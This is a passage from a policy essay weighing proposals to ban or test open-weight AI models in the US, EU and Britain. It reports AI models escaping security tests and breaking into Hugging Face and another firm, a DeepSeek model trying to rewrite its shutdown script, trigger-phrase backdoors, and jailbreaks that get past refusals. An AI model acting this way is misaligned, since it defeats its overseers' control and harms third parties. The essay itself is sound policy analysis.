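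Jacob Robinson argues that SAFE would end open-weight releases. The powers to test and block models do not justify so strong a claim, because developers could still release models that met the standards, but the liability rule might justify it. If developers were liable for every copy, they would face unlimited claims over software they gave away and cannot monitor, and most company lawyers would advise against publishing a capable agent on those terms. The risk would be much smaller, and Robinson's conclusion too strong, if liability ended once someone else had substantially changed the model.

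Legislators have differed on when responsibility for a modified model should pass from its original developer to whoever modified it. SB 1047 would have transferred responsibility only to someone who had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Removing a model's refusals costs a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer would have remained responsible for most altered copies. The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan defines "material modification", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. A lower threshold for what is material would shift more responsibility from developers to hobbyists.

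### The Ban Superintelligence Act

On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez unveiled a bill that goes much further. H.R. 10538 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Below that level, laboratories would need a permit to work on "advanced" AI and would have to give the department complete access to their computers and data centers. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for the worst offenders and 10-year industry bans for individuals, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

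The bill's effect on open weights would depend on the department's secretary, who could define "advanced" AI and move the threshold as the technology changes. At first, only a few large companies would presumably need permits. But small models keep improving, and one that fits on a gaming graphics card might eventually do what an advanced model does now. If the secretary kept the threshold at a fixed level of ability, a hobbyist who fine-tuned such a model at home might then need a permit. Nothing suggests that the sponsors have hobbyists in mind, and running a model is not the same as developing one.

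The bill also needs more support. Wilkins writes that it is gaining momentum among Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, but that moderates have not committed to it. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### The European Union's AI Act

An existing EU law is lenient toward most open models. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. A developer is exempt from the documentation duties if it makes the weights public under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Apache license on Qwen4-35B-A3B qualifies, but a license that forbids commercial use does not.

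This exemption ends for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test for serious dangers, reduce them, report incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the weights are open. A common approximation shows which models that covers:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

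Alibaba said it trained the Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens. Training a 31-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for each token on that much text would take about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, two-thirds of the threshold. The model would reach the threshold at about 54 trillion tokens. Qwen4-35B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion parameters per token, would need over 500 trillion. The formula leaves out later training and the computing used to generate artificial training data, so the true total for a small model could be closer to the threshold. Although the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, most models that fit on a home computer are probably exempt.

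Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the 31-billion-parameter example, that threshold is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A good consumer graphics card performing 100 trillion operations a second would take roughly 700 years to perform that many.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although a recall would not reach downloaded copies. A person who uses AI for purely private purposes has no duties as a user under the EU AI Act.

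### Britain's offense of possession

Few laws ban possessing a model. The clearest example is Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the House of Commons passed in June 2025. It makes it an offense to possess, make, adapt or supply a tool designed to generate sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The bill's definition of a tool covers electronic files as well as programs, so it can include model weights on a home computer.

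The offense depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for, while SAFE and MONITOR are based on how dangerous a model is. An ordinary image generator does not become illegal to own because a criminal could misuse it, but a version fine-tuned on abuse images is illegal, and anyone who knowingly downloads that version also risks prosecution. The rule would be hard to extend to biological weapons or hacking, because the models that worry officials in those areas are mostly general ones that nobody built for such uses.

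In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let approved developers and child-protection groups test whether ordinary models could produce such images. Without it, a tester could commit a crime by getting a model to produce one.

### Which proposals reach a person at home

The table lists the main measures, with the kind of ban each would impose.

| Measure | Type | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty or sanction | Status |
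|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's S. 321 | Category, by country | Importing Chinese AI; AI work with Chinese entities | Anyone in the United States; Americans abroad | 20 years in prison, $1 million | In committee since January 2025 |
| ENFORCE Act | Conditional | Exporting certain AI systems without a license | Exporters, arguably including anyone who posts weights | 20 years in prison, $1 million | Lapsed in January 2025 |
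| FRONTIER Act, revised | Conditional | Releasing a model the government has blocked | Frontier developers | Release blocked | Proposed in 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Conditional | Releasing an advanced model without approval | Frontier developers | Release refused | Introduced in December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Conditional | Using or releasing a model that fails federal standards | Frontier developers | Release blocked, civil penalties, damages | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
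| Kill-switch bill | Conditional; a category ban in effect if it covers downloaded copies | Operating without a means of shutdown | "Covered" companies | $20 million a day | Proposed in the House in 2026 |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Conditional | Superintelligence; work on advanced AI without a permit | AI laboratories and their staff | 20 years in prison | Proposed in the House in 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Conditional | Supplying a high-risk general model without testing and safeguards | Developers | 3% of revenue or €15 million | In force |
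| British possession offense | Conditional, by purpose | Making, holding or supplying tools for child abuse images | Anyone | 5 years in prison | Passed the Commons in June 2025 |

Only two of these measures would clearly restrict what an ordinary person may keep on or download to their own computer. The British offense applies to possession, but only of a tool made for one crime. Hawley's bill could apply to a person who downloads a Chinese model from abroad, even for a harmless use. The Ban Superintelligence Act might later apply to some hobbyists if the secretary set the threshold low enough.

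The bills with the most support, SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, target developers. Under any of them, a tenant who already has Gemma at home could keep asking it about an eviction notice. The bills could still affect the tenant if they led Google to delay, weaken or withhold its next model.

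## The case for banning dangerous open-weight models

Few people now campaign openly for a ban on every open-weight model. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known call for one. Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024), in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, quote him comparing the open-sourcing of big models to "being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack". *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated* (2026), an essay on a personal website, calls for "licensed access, controlled distribution, mandatory evaluation, and accountability".

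The serious case is for a conditional ban on open-weight models. When the blogger Scott Alexander looked for the leader of the anti-open-weight side in August 2026, he found that "Nobody's admitted to it" (Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop the development of superintelligence, but even its head, Malo Bourgon, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "we should open source all the ones we can" that don't carry catastrophic risks, according to openparliament.ca.

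### How a release could lead to mass harm

The safety argument has four steps, and each depends on a premise that could turn out to be false.

1. The developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. This assumes that people copy the weights before anyone discovers the danger.
2. Users can remove the model's safeguards. This assumes that the dangerous ability stays in the weights once the refusals are gone.
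3. Nobody can monitor how people use the model. This assumes that misusers run it on computers no one else is watching.
4. If the model is capable enough, a few misusers could do mass harm. This assumes that it gives attackers something they lack and that defenders cannot keep up.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that a developer who publishes a model's weights can never withdraw it, which is the best-supported claim in the case for a ban.

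Safeguards are easy to remove because of the way developers add them. Kim (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Problem* that refusal training teaches a model not to use its dangerous knowledge but leaves the knowledge in the weights. Most misusers would not have to remove the safeguards themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already has thousands of versions of advanced models without their safeguards.

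Some models can be misused without alteration. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can find a way into a computer system and write the code to exploit it without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but UK AISI had a similar experience with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its testers got past the model's refusals of hacking tasks by asking again a few times.

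The premise about ability could fail if developers removed dangerous material before training. Kim describes an experiment in which researchers filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then did little better than chance on tests of that knowledge, and they still scored well below unfiltered models after further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed. But the models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the conversation, for instance through a search tool. Filtering would also be much harder for hacking, since finding a flaw in a program takes largely the same skill whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it.

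The steps on monitoring and mass harm conflict. A misuser can run a small model in complete privacy, but the most capable models often need rented servers, where a cloud provider could notice the misuse. GLM-5.3 falls between the two, with 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits, its weights take 160 GB and need seven 24 GB graphics cards, which is too much for most homes but well within a criminal gang's budget.

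The claim about mass harm is the most disputed, and it is strongest for biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a capable model could help someone weaponize a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. MacCarthy, whose argument appears below, recounts how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, but that doesn't show that its instructions would work or that a novice could follow them.

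### Whether to wait for an attack

Even if all four steps are right, a government could wait for the first serious attack and ban dangerous models then. Alexander favors this. He expects AI to make terrorists slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, so an early attack with few deaths would provoke a ban before anyone could kill millions. He also points out that the median death toll of the biological attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero.

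Alexander himself gives the best reply, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban passed after an attack would also leave the model the attackers used in circulation. Waiting is easier to defend for hacking, where attacks happen every day and a rise would be visible.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the cost

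In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than keeping them on servers with good safeguards.

Most of that average comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like it by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone, the increase would have to be about 0.33 percentage points. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, since it depends on how many people with at least slight competence would attempt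 such an attack.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion annually, and Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights are that large. Yet he thinks publication is probably worth it, because open weights let outside researchers study how to prevent an AI takeover and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and advises people worried about one not to campaign against publishing weights.

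Greenblatt's figures are therefore a good argument for a ban for anyone who thinks a takeover is much less likely. He agrees that the benefits of open weights would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to hosted models. One commenter on his post found little sign that safety researchers had used DeepSeek's large models, and said they mostly worked with small ones. If so, banning only the large models would do little harm to safety research, though Greenblatt expects researchers to use bigger models in time.

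Even by his own reckoning, publishing a model would probably become harmful once it could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or survive and copy itself without human help. He is less certain about a model that could significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons, but thinks publishing it would probably be bad too.

### Why a test needs a ban behind it

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that mandatory safety reviews are ineffective unless the government bans models that fail. Without a ban, a developer could receive a bad result and publish the weights the next day. MacCarthy still calls a ban on all open models "a terrible idea".

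MacCarthy mainly criticizes the Trump administration's decision to exempt open models from its review. During a security test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in letting the successor skip the tests just because anyone will be able to download it.

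He is less convincing on safeguards. He argues that people can strip them from hosted models too, so the possibility of removal is no reason to leave them out of open ones. That is a fair argument for requiring safeguards, but developers have more control over hosted models. OpenAI can close the account of a customer who fine-tunes its hosted model for crime, while Z.ai can do nothing about a downloaded copy. If safeguards on open models offer so little protection, the danger depends on what the model can do without them, and the only way to limit that danger after training is to withhold the weights.

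### Guns, illegal images and people who ignore the law

One obvious objection is that a ban would stop only people who obey it. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that legitimate American companies would lose access while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun control, yet many countries ban guns, and that governments outlaw copyright infringement and sexual images of children even though some people break those laws. A ban could be enforced against Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, and he expects it to push dangerous models into the same underground market as stolen credit cards.

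The comparison with guns answers the claim that an imperfect ban is useless. Many people who would misuse a model are impulsive or lazy, and some would give up if it were harder to download. But guns have to be manufactured and smuggled, and the police can seize them, whereas anyone can copy weights almost for free. Illegal images are therefore a closer parallel.

That parallel has limits too. Each viewing of an illegal image harms the child in it again, so a law that halves the number of viewers prevents a lot of harm. A ban on dangerous models is meant to stop a handful of attackers. If it deterred nine in ten potential biological attackers, the risk would fall by nine-tenths only if the remaining tenth were no more capable than the rest. Finding a banned file is much easier than growing a virus, so a ban may not stop the most determined attackers, who are probably also more capable.

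Illegal images also have almost no lawful use, and nearly every country bans them. But a model that can help design a weapon can also help design a drug, and a Chinese company can lawfully publish it from Beijing. MacCarthy accepts that foreign servers and companies are the real enforcement problem. He proposes an agreement with China on narrow shared dangers, such as biological weapons. He would also require any model sold in the United States to meet American safety rules, which would give Washington something to bargain with.

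### The national-security case against Chinese models

Most of the pressure for restrictions in Washington comes from worries about China. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a license to use their models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE. Officials and critics have four main complaints about Chinese models.

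One is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Banning the resulting model could deter such copying because the developer would lose customers. But any wrong lies in how the company trained the model, and would be the same if the weights were private. In its July letter, hosted by Microsoft (2026), the industry asks for targeted legal measures against unlawful extraction and defends distillation itself as a common technique.

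Hidden flaws are a better reason to care about where a model comes from. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes the computer scientist James Landay, who warns that users may not know what is inside a model or whether it will "phone home" with their data. Weights alone cannot send data anywhere, though the software that runs them can. But a developer could train a model to write insecure code when its input contains a particular phrase. Testers who didn't know the phrase might never find the flaw, so it could be reasonable to exclude a developer because a hostile government might control it.

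Censorship is easier to fix, because users can train it out of a model just as they can remove safeguards. Chinese models often avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, but in 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about such subjects.

The remaining complaint about open-weight models is dependence on Chinese developers. Singapore's national AI program builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and American companies increasingly use Chinese models too, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*. A Chinese developer could withhold the weights of new models, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship, but it could not switch off those it had already released, so dependence on a Chinese hosted model would be worse.

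These complaints support a rule based on where a model comes from, while the safety argument supports one based on what it can do. The table shows how differently the two rules would treat the same models.

| Model | Ban on Chinese models | Ban on models that fail a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, used to translate menus | Banned | Allowed if it passes |
| GLM-5.3 | Banned | Banned if it fails |
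| An American open model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 | Allowed | Banned if it fails |
| A model the Chinese army trains in secret | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Someone can consistently support either ban and reject the other. Amodei most fears the model in the last row of the table, and he thinks that danger doesn't depend on whether Chinese companies publish their weights. He adds that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists or criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

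### Tiered release

Some supporters of restriction would rather limit who can get a dangerous model than ban it outright. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a tiered system. Most models would stay open to everyone. For a model above a safety threshold, only vetted researchers could download the weights, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use it without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

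With vetted downloads, a single leak makes a model public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A sandbox avoids this by keeping the weights on a server, but that removes much of what makes open models useful.

Z.ai tried a milder restriction with GLM-5.3. It gave the model to selected security partners first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The delay gave defenders a short head start but no lasting protection. By comparison, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview came about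 five months before Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities.

### Where to set the limit

A limit based on the computing used in training is the easiest to check. MIRI's proposed treaty against superintelligence, described in its *Summary* (2026), would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also cover clusters of computers as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. MIRI estimates that one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so a household would need roughly 48 to 160 ordinary machines to reach that limit.

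MIRI's limits would leave most household use alone, as intended, but they could still prevent companies from making the models that households run. The 31-billion-parameter model in the EU example would take about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, nearly seven times MIRI's limit. A model like Qwen4-35B-A3B would take only about 6.5 × 10²³ for the same amount of text and would be legal under monitoring, though both models fit on the same graphics card. Distillation makes training compute an even poorer guide to danger, since it lets a developer reach a given level of ability with much less compute.

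A limit based on ability fits the safety argument better but is harder to set. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss after fine-tuning a copy for malicious tasks and concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard lets each new model be slightly more dangerous than the last, so a series of acceptable releases can end at a model that nobody would have approved at the start. A fixed limit, such as banning any model that lets novices complete a particular step in making a weapon, avoids this.

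Someone other than the developer should probably decide, because the developer gains from a lenient answer. Özcan and colleagues would have government safety institutes set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology, perhaps using classified information. Secrecy would keep the tests from becoming a guide for terrorists but would also make it hard for a developer to challenge a bad decision. Greenblatt would prefer an impartial body with public legitimacy and suggests a citizens' assembly.

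At first, a fixed limit on ability would probably still allow most models that people run on home computers. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, and the small ones are generally less capable. But small models are improving, and one may eventually reach the limit. The commenter on Greenblatt's post argues that developers could filter biology out of small models with little loss to users, because people who need it would choose a larger model anyway. Keeping small models under a limit on hacking ability would hurt users more, since many people run them at home to write and debug software.

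## The case against a ban, and the proposal to test instead

Most opponents of a ban accept that open-weight models carry some danger. The July 2026 industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it argues that a ban would do more harm than good. Some of its reasons apply only to a ban on the whole category, while others also apply to a ban limited to dangerous models.

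### Privacy and cost

Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) explains why the London law firm uses both closed and open-weight models. Closed models are often better for drafting and general analysis, but open-weight models matter for material that cannot leave the firm's systems, such as classified or legally privileged documents. A clinic has the same problem with patient notes. Hosted services can promise confidentiality by contract, but a court can override the promise. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve consumers' ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones, as possible evidence in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit. The order did not affect people running models on their own machines.

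Privacy is a good argument against banning all open-weight models, but a weaker one against banning only those that fail a safety test. Summarizing a medical record doesn't require hacking ability, so most confidential work could continue on models that would pass any plausible safety test. Security testing is an exception. According to Mishcon de Reya, hosted models regularly refuse to help testers attack a client's systems, even with the client's written permission, and running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do that work.

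The cost argument matters most to businesses and heavy users, since anyone can ask ChatGPT a few questions for free. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at roughly a fifth of the price. Small local models are cheaper still for someone who already owns the computer. A hobbyist ran Qwen4-35B-A3B at 127 tokens a second, a rate that produces a million tokens in about 2.2 hours. A computer drawing 450 watts would use about 1 kilowatt-hour in that time, which costs most Americans less than 25 cents.

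### Dependence on a few suppliers

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert and the technology writer Kevin Xu call Anthropic and OpenAI a "duopoly" in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, a June 2026 op-ed. They complain that Anthropic reduced its most advanced model's abilities when customers used it to improve a competing model. They see open-weight models as the only counterweight that start-ups, universities and businesses have. They compare these models to Linux, the free operating system that now runs most of the world's cloud computers.

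The parallel with Linux is imperfect because volunteers could write Linux on their own computers but could not train a trillion-parameter model on them. Open-weight competition therefore lasts only as long as some company is willing to pay for the training and give away the model, and Alibaba has already stopped giving away its flagship.

Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, makes the opposite economic argument, calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) replies that customers who value the best models will keep paying for them, and that if customers switch, the best model wasn't worth its price. This doesn't fully answer Ball, because a model can be worth its price and still never earn back its training costs if a free model that is nearly as good appears a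 few months later.

Customers can also lose access to hosted models suddenly. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline for a time. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 a day later and cited the restriction as evidence that American models were unreliable, according to The Next Web. A company that has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. These customers want open weights because nobody can withdraw them, which is also why safety advocates object to them.

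Researchers need stable access too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research," according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Some research on how models work requires the weights. Open weights also make experiments repeatable. Anyone can still download Llama 3 and rerun its part of the Oxford trial on medical advice, but they can rerun the GPT-4o part only if OpenAI still offers the same version.

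Lambert and Xu go further and argue that openness makes models safer, quoting the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The saying is less true of weights than of ordinary code, because a programmer can read code and correct the faulty line, but nobody can do that with 30 billion weights.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Opponents of a ban also argue that defenders need open-weight models, and their best example is a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI models carried out the attack after escaping from a hacking test for which OpenAI had reduced their refusals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the break-in but was written before the company knew that OpenAI's models had carried it out.

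The agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines. From there they collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's AI-based monitoring detected the attack. Hugging Face then had to show a model more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands, to find out what the agents had done.

Hugging Face tried hosted models first, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes a later Hugging Face post that names the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. The attackers' data and the credentials mentioned in it never left the company's systems.

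Hugging Face confirms that it used a locally run open-weight model in its response. The case shows that hosted models' safeguards can block a defender doing urgent, lawful work, but not that only an open-weight model could have helped. Anthropic could give approved security teams a version of Claude with fewer refusals, and Mishcon de Reya favors tiered access of this kind. But a team would need approval before an attack began, and it would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

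GLM-5.2 would also be useful to an attacker because it processes attack code. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable local model ready but added that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

A ban on open weights would not have prevented this attack, because the attacking models were closed. A ban on Chinese models would have deprived Hugging Face of GLM-5.2, the model it ended up using, while a conditional ban would have done so only if GLM-5.2 had failed the test. GLM-5.2 is also too big for an ordinary computer, which is a problem for small organizations. One commenter on the disclosure said four of Nvidia's small desktop AI machines were enough to run it for this kind of work.

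Stout extends the argument to everyday security. He writes that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, and that free local models may be the only affordable way to check email for phishing or review logs on that scale. Many of those tasks are simple enough for models that would pass a safety test. Amodei disputes the wider claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

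### Where the use would go

Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restrictions may move dangerous activity instead of stopping it. If people lose legal access to open-weight models and get no supervised alternative, he expects them to turn to informal channels or to providers not bound by Western rules, where regulators would see less of what they do.

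His evidence is indirect, since his two examples show people getting around other restrictions, not a ban on open weights. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organization had banned. American prosecutors also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

The argument fits home use poorly, because nobody supervises a model running at home today and a ban could not make that use less visible. It fits other uses better. A ban could reduce what outsiders learn from Hugging Face, where they can count downloads and find versions stripped of safeguards. It could also push businesses from American hosting companies, which can keep logs and answer to American courts, to foreign ones that do not.

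Gomes expects a ban to hurt poorer countries most. He cites research that found only 30 countries had AI chips for rent in public clouds. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power, and China has about 15%. A hospital in a country without such chips can send its data abroad or download a small model and adapt it to the local language.

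How much that hospital would lose depends on the ban. A rule against Americans using Chinese models would barely affect it. If the United States stopped American companies from publishing weights, the hospital could still download Chinese ones. Brookings expects a similar result from restrictions on Chinese models, and compares them with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices at home while Chinese manufacturers took over markets elsewhere. A joint ban by the United States and China would hurt the hospital most, and would also be the most likely to work.

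Gomes would still control open-weight models by building checks into the chips that run them. Depending on what the chips recorded, this could take away some of the privacy that draws people to local models.

### Amodei's alternative

Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. In a post the company published three days after the letter's date, Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and rejected a ban on the whole category. He acknowledged that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that had never been his goal.

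He also proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on large-scale distillation. Under his proposal, all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, must be tested before release for dangers involving hacking, biology and the model's own behavior. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wrote that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

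Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thinks this amounts to an indirect ban. He paraphrases Amodei's position as wanting to "ban all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible." He accepts that chip controls are not aimed at open models, but argues that a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety, because testing would catch a dangerous ability however the model acquired it. He also argues that compulsory testing could become paperwork only the largest companies can afford.

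Amodei proposes the crackdown on distillation mainly to stop an authoritarian government from overtaking the United States, a danger that testing models for misuse would not address. Masnick is right, though, that it would hurt cheaper competitors, while a developer such as Google, which can distill from its own larger models, would lose nothing. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. He concludes that Anthropic should guard its service better. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes sending complaints like Anthropic's to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property.

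Just Security supports Amodei's testing proposal and would allow a model onto the American market only after it passed. China would have little basis to object in principle, since it already screens AI models for political content before the public can use them. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has proposed an industry body that could run the tests under government supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

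Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, would put the burden of proof on the government. He argues in *Responsibility follows control* that developers should test their models, but that a government should block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger. If a test gave an unclear result, Buytaert would let the developer publish the model, while Just Security's rule would block it. Buytaert's second condition would also make it hard for one country to justify blocking any release, because stopping an American model would achieve little if a comparable Chinese one were already available.

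### Whether an open-weight model could pass

If no open-weight model could pass the test, Masnick would be right that Amodei's terms amount to a ban. Many developers would be exempt because their models would be too weak to require testing. For the others, the most detailed guide is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026). They work at the safety organization Concordia AI and at Z.ai, so some of them have a commercial reason to want a test that open models can pass, but their procedure is demanding.

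Under the testing proposal, a developer would first filter dangerous material out of the training data. Before release, it would attack its own model, for example by fine-tuning a copy to be as harmful as possible, and judge the model by what that copy could do. It would then compare the copy's abilities with what people can already get from other tools. If even the altered copy posed an acceptable risk, the developer could publish the weights. In an intermediate case, it could release the model in stages or let only vetted researchers download it. If the model crossed a "red line", such as a severe biological danger, the developer would have to withhold the weights.

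Testing a model without outside safeguards can change the result. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters and 40% without them. A regulator that allowed a rate of up to 20% would approve the hosted service and reject the same model's downloadable weights. In December DeepSeek adopted a policy requiring separate approvals for the service and the weights.

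Filtering gives an open-weight developer a realistic way to pass a test for biological dangers, but it helps little with hacking. Under a fixed limit on hacking ability, the developer of a very strong coding model would have to make it worse at programming or keep the weights private. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Amodei's "public good" might soon exclude all the best ones. Masnick's charge is plausible for the strongest coding models, but much less so for the smaller models people run at home.

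A model that fails the test could still be released later. Tse and colleagues would consider how well society can defend itself, so a model that was too dangerous to publish in July might be acceptable in January, after defenders had used a hosted version to find and fix weaknesses. The delay would still do harm by putting open-weight models further behind closed ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an official British estimate that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Holding back every release for six months would increase that gap to between ten and thirteen months. Hedlin wants the United States to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority.

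Masnick's concern about expense is reasonable too. Amodei's exemption depends on what a model can do, regardless of who made it, so a small team that fine-tuned a powerful open-weight model might need a test it could not afford. Free government testing would solve much of this problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has already made a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, which suggests that such reviews are practical. Developers would also need to know the rules in advance. In August the White House had no plans to publish the framework for its voluntary reviews, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

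Some open-weight developers seem willing to accept safety duties. Özcan and colleagues note that Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, has reportedly committed to the European Union's voluntary code, which encourages developers of such models to focus on safeguards before release.

### Commercial interests

Nearly every company in this debate stands to gain or lose money. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the discussion. The table lists the main groups.

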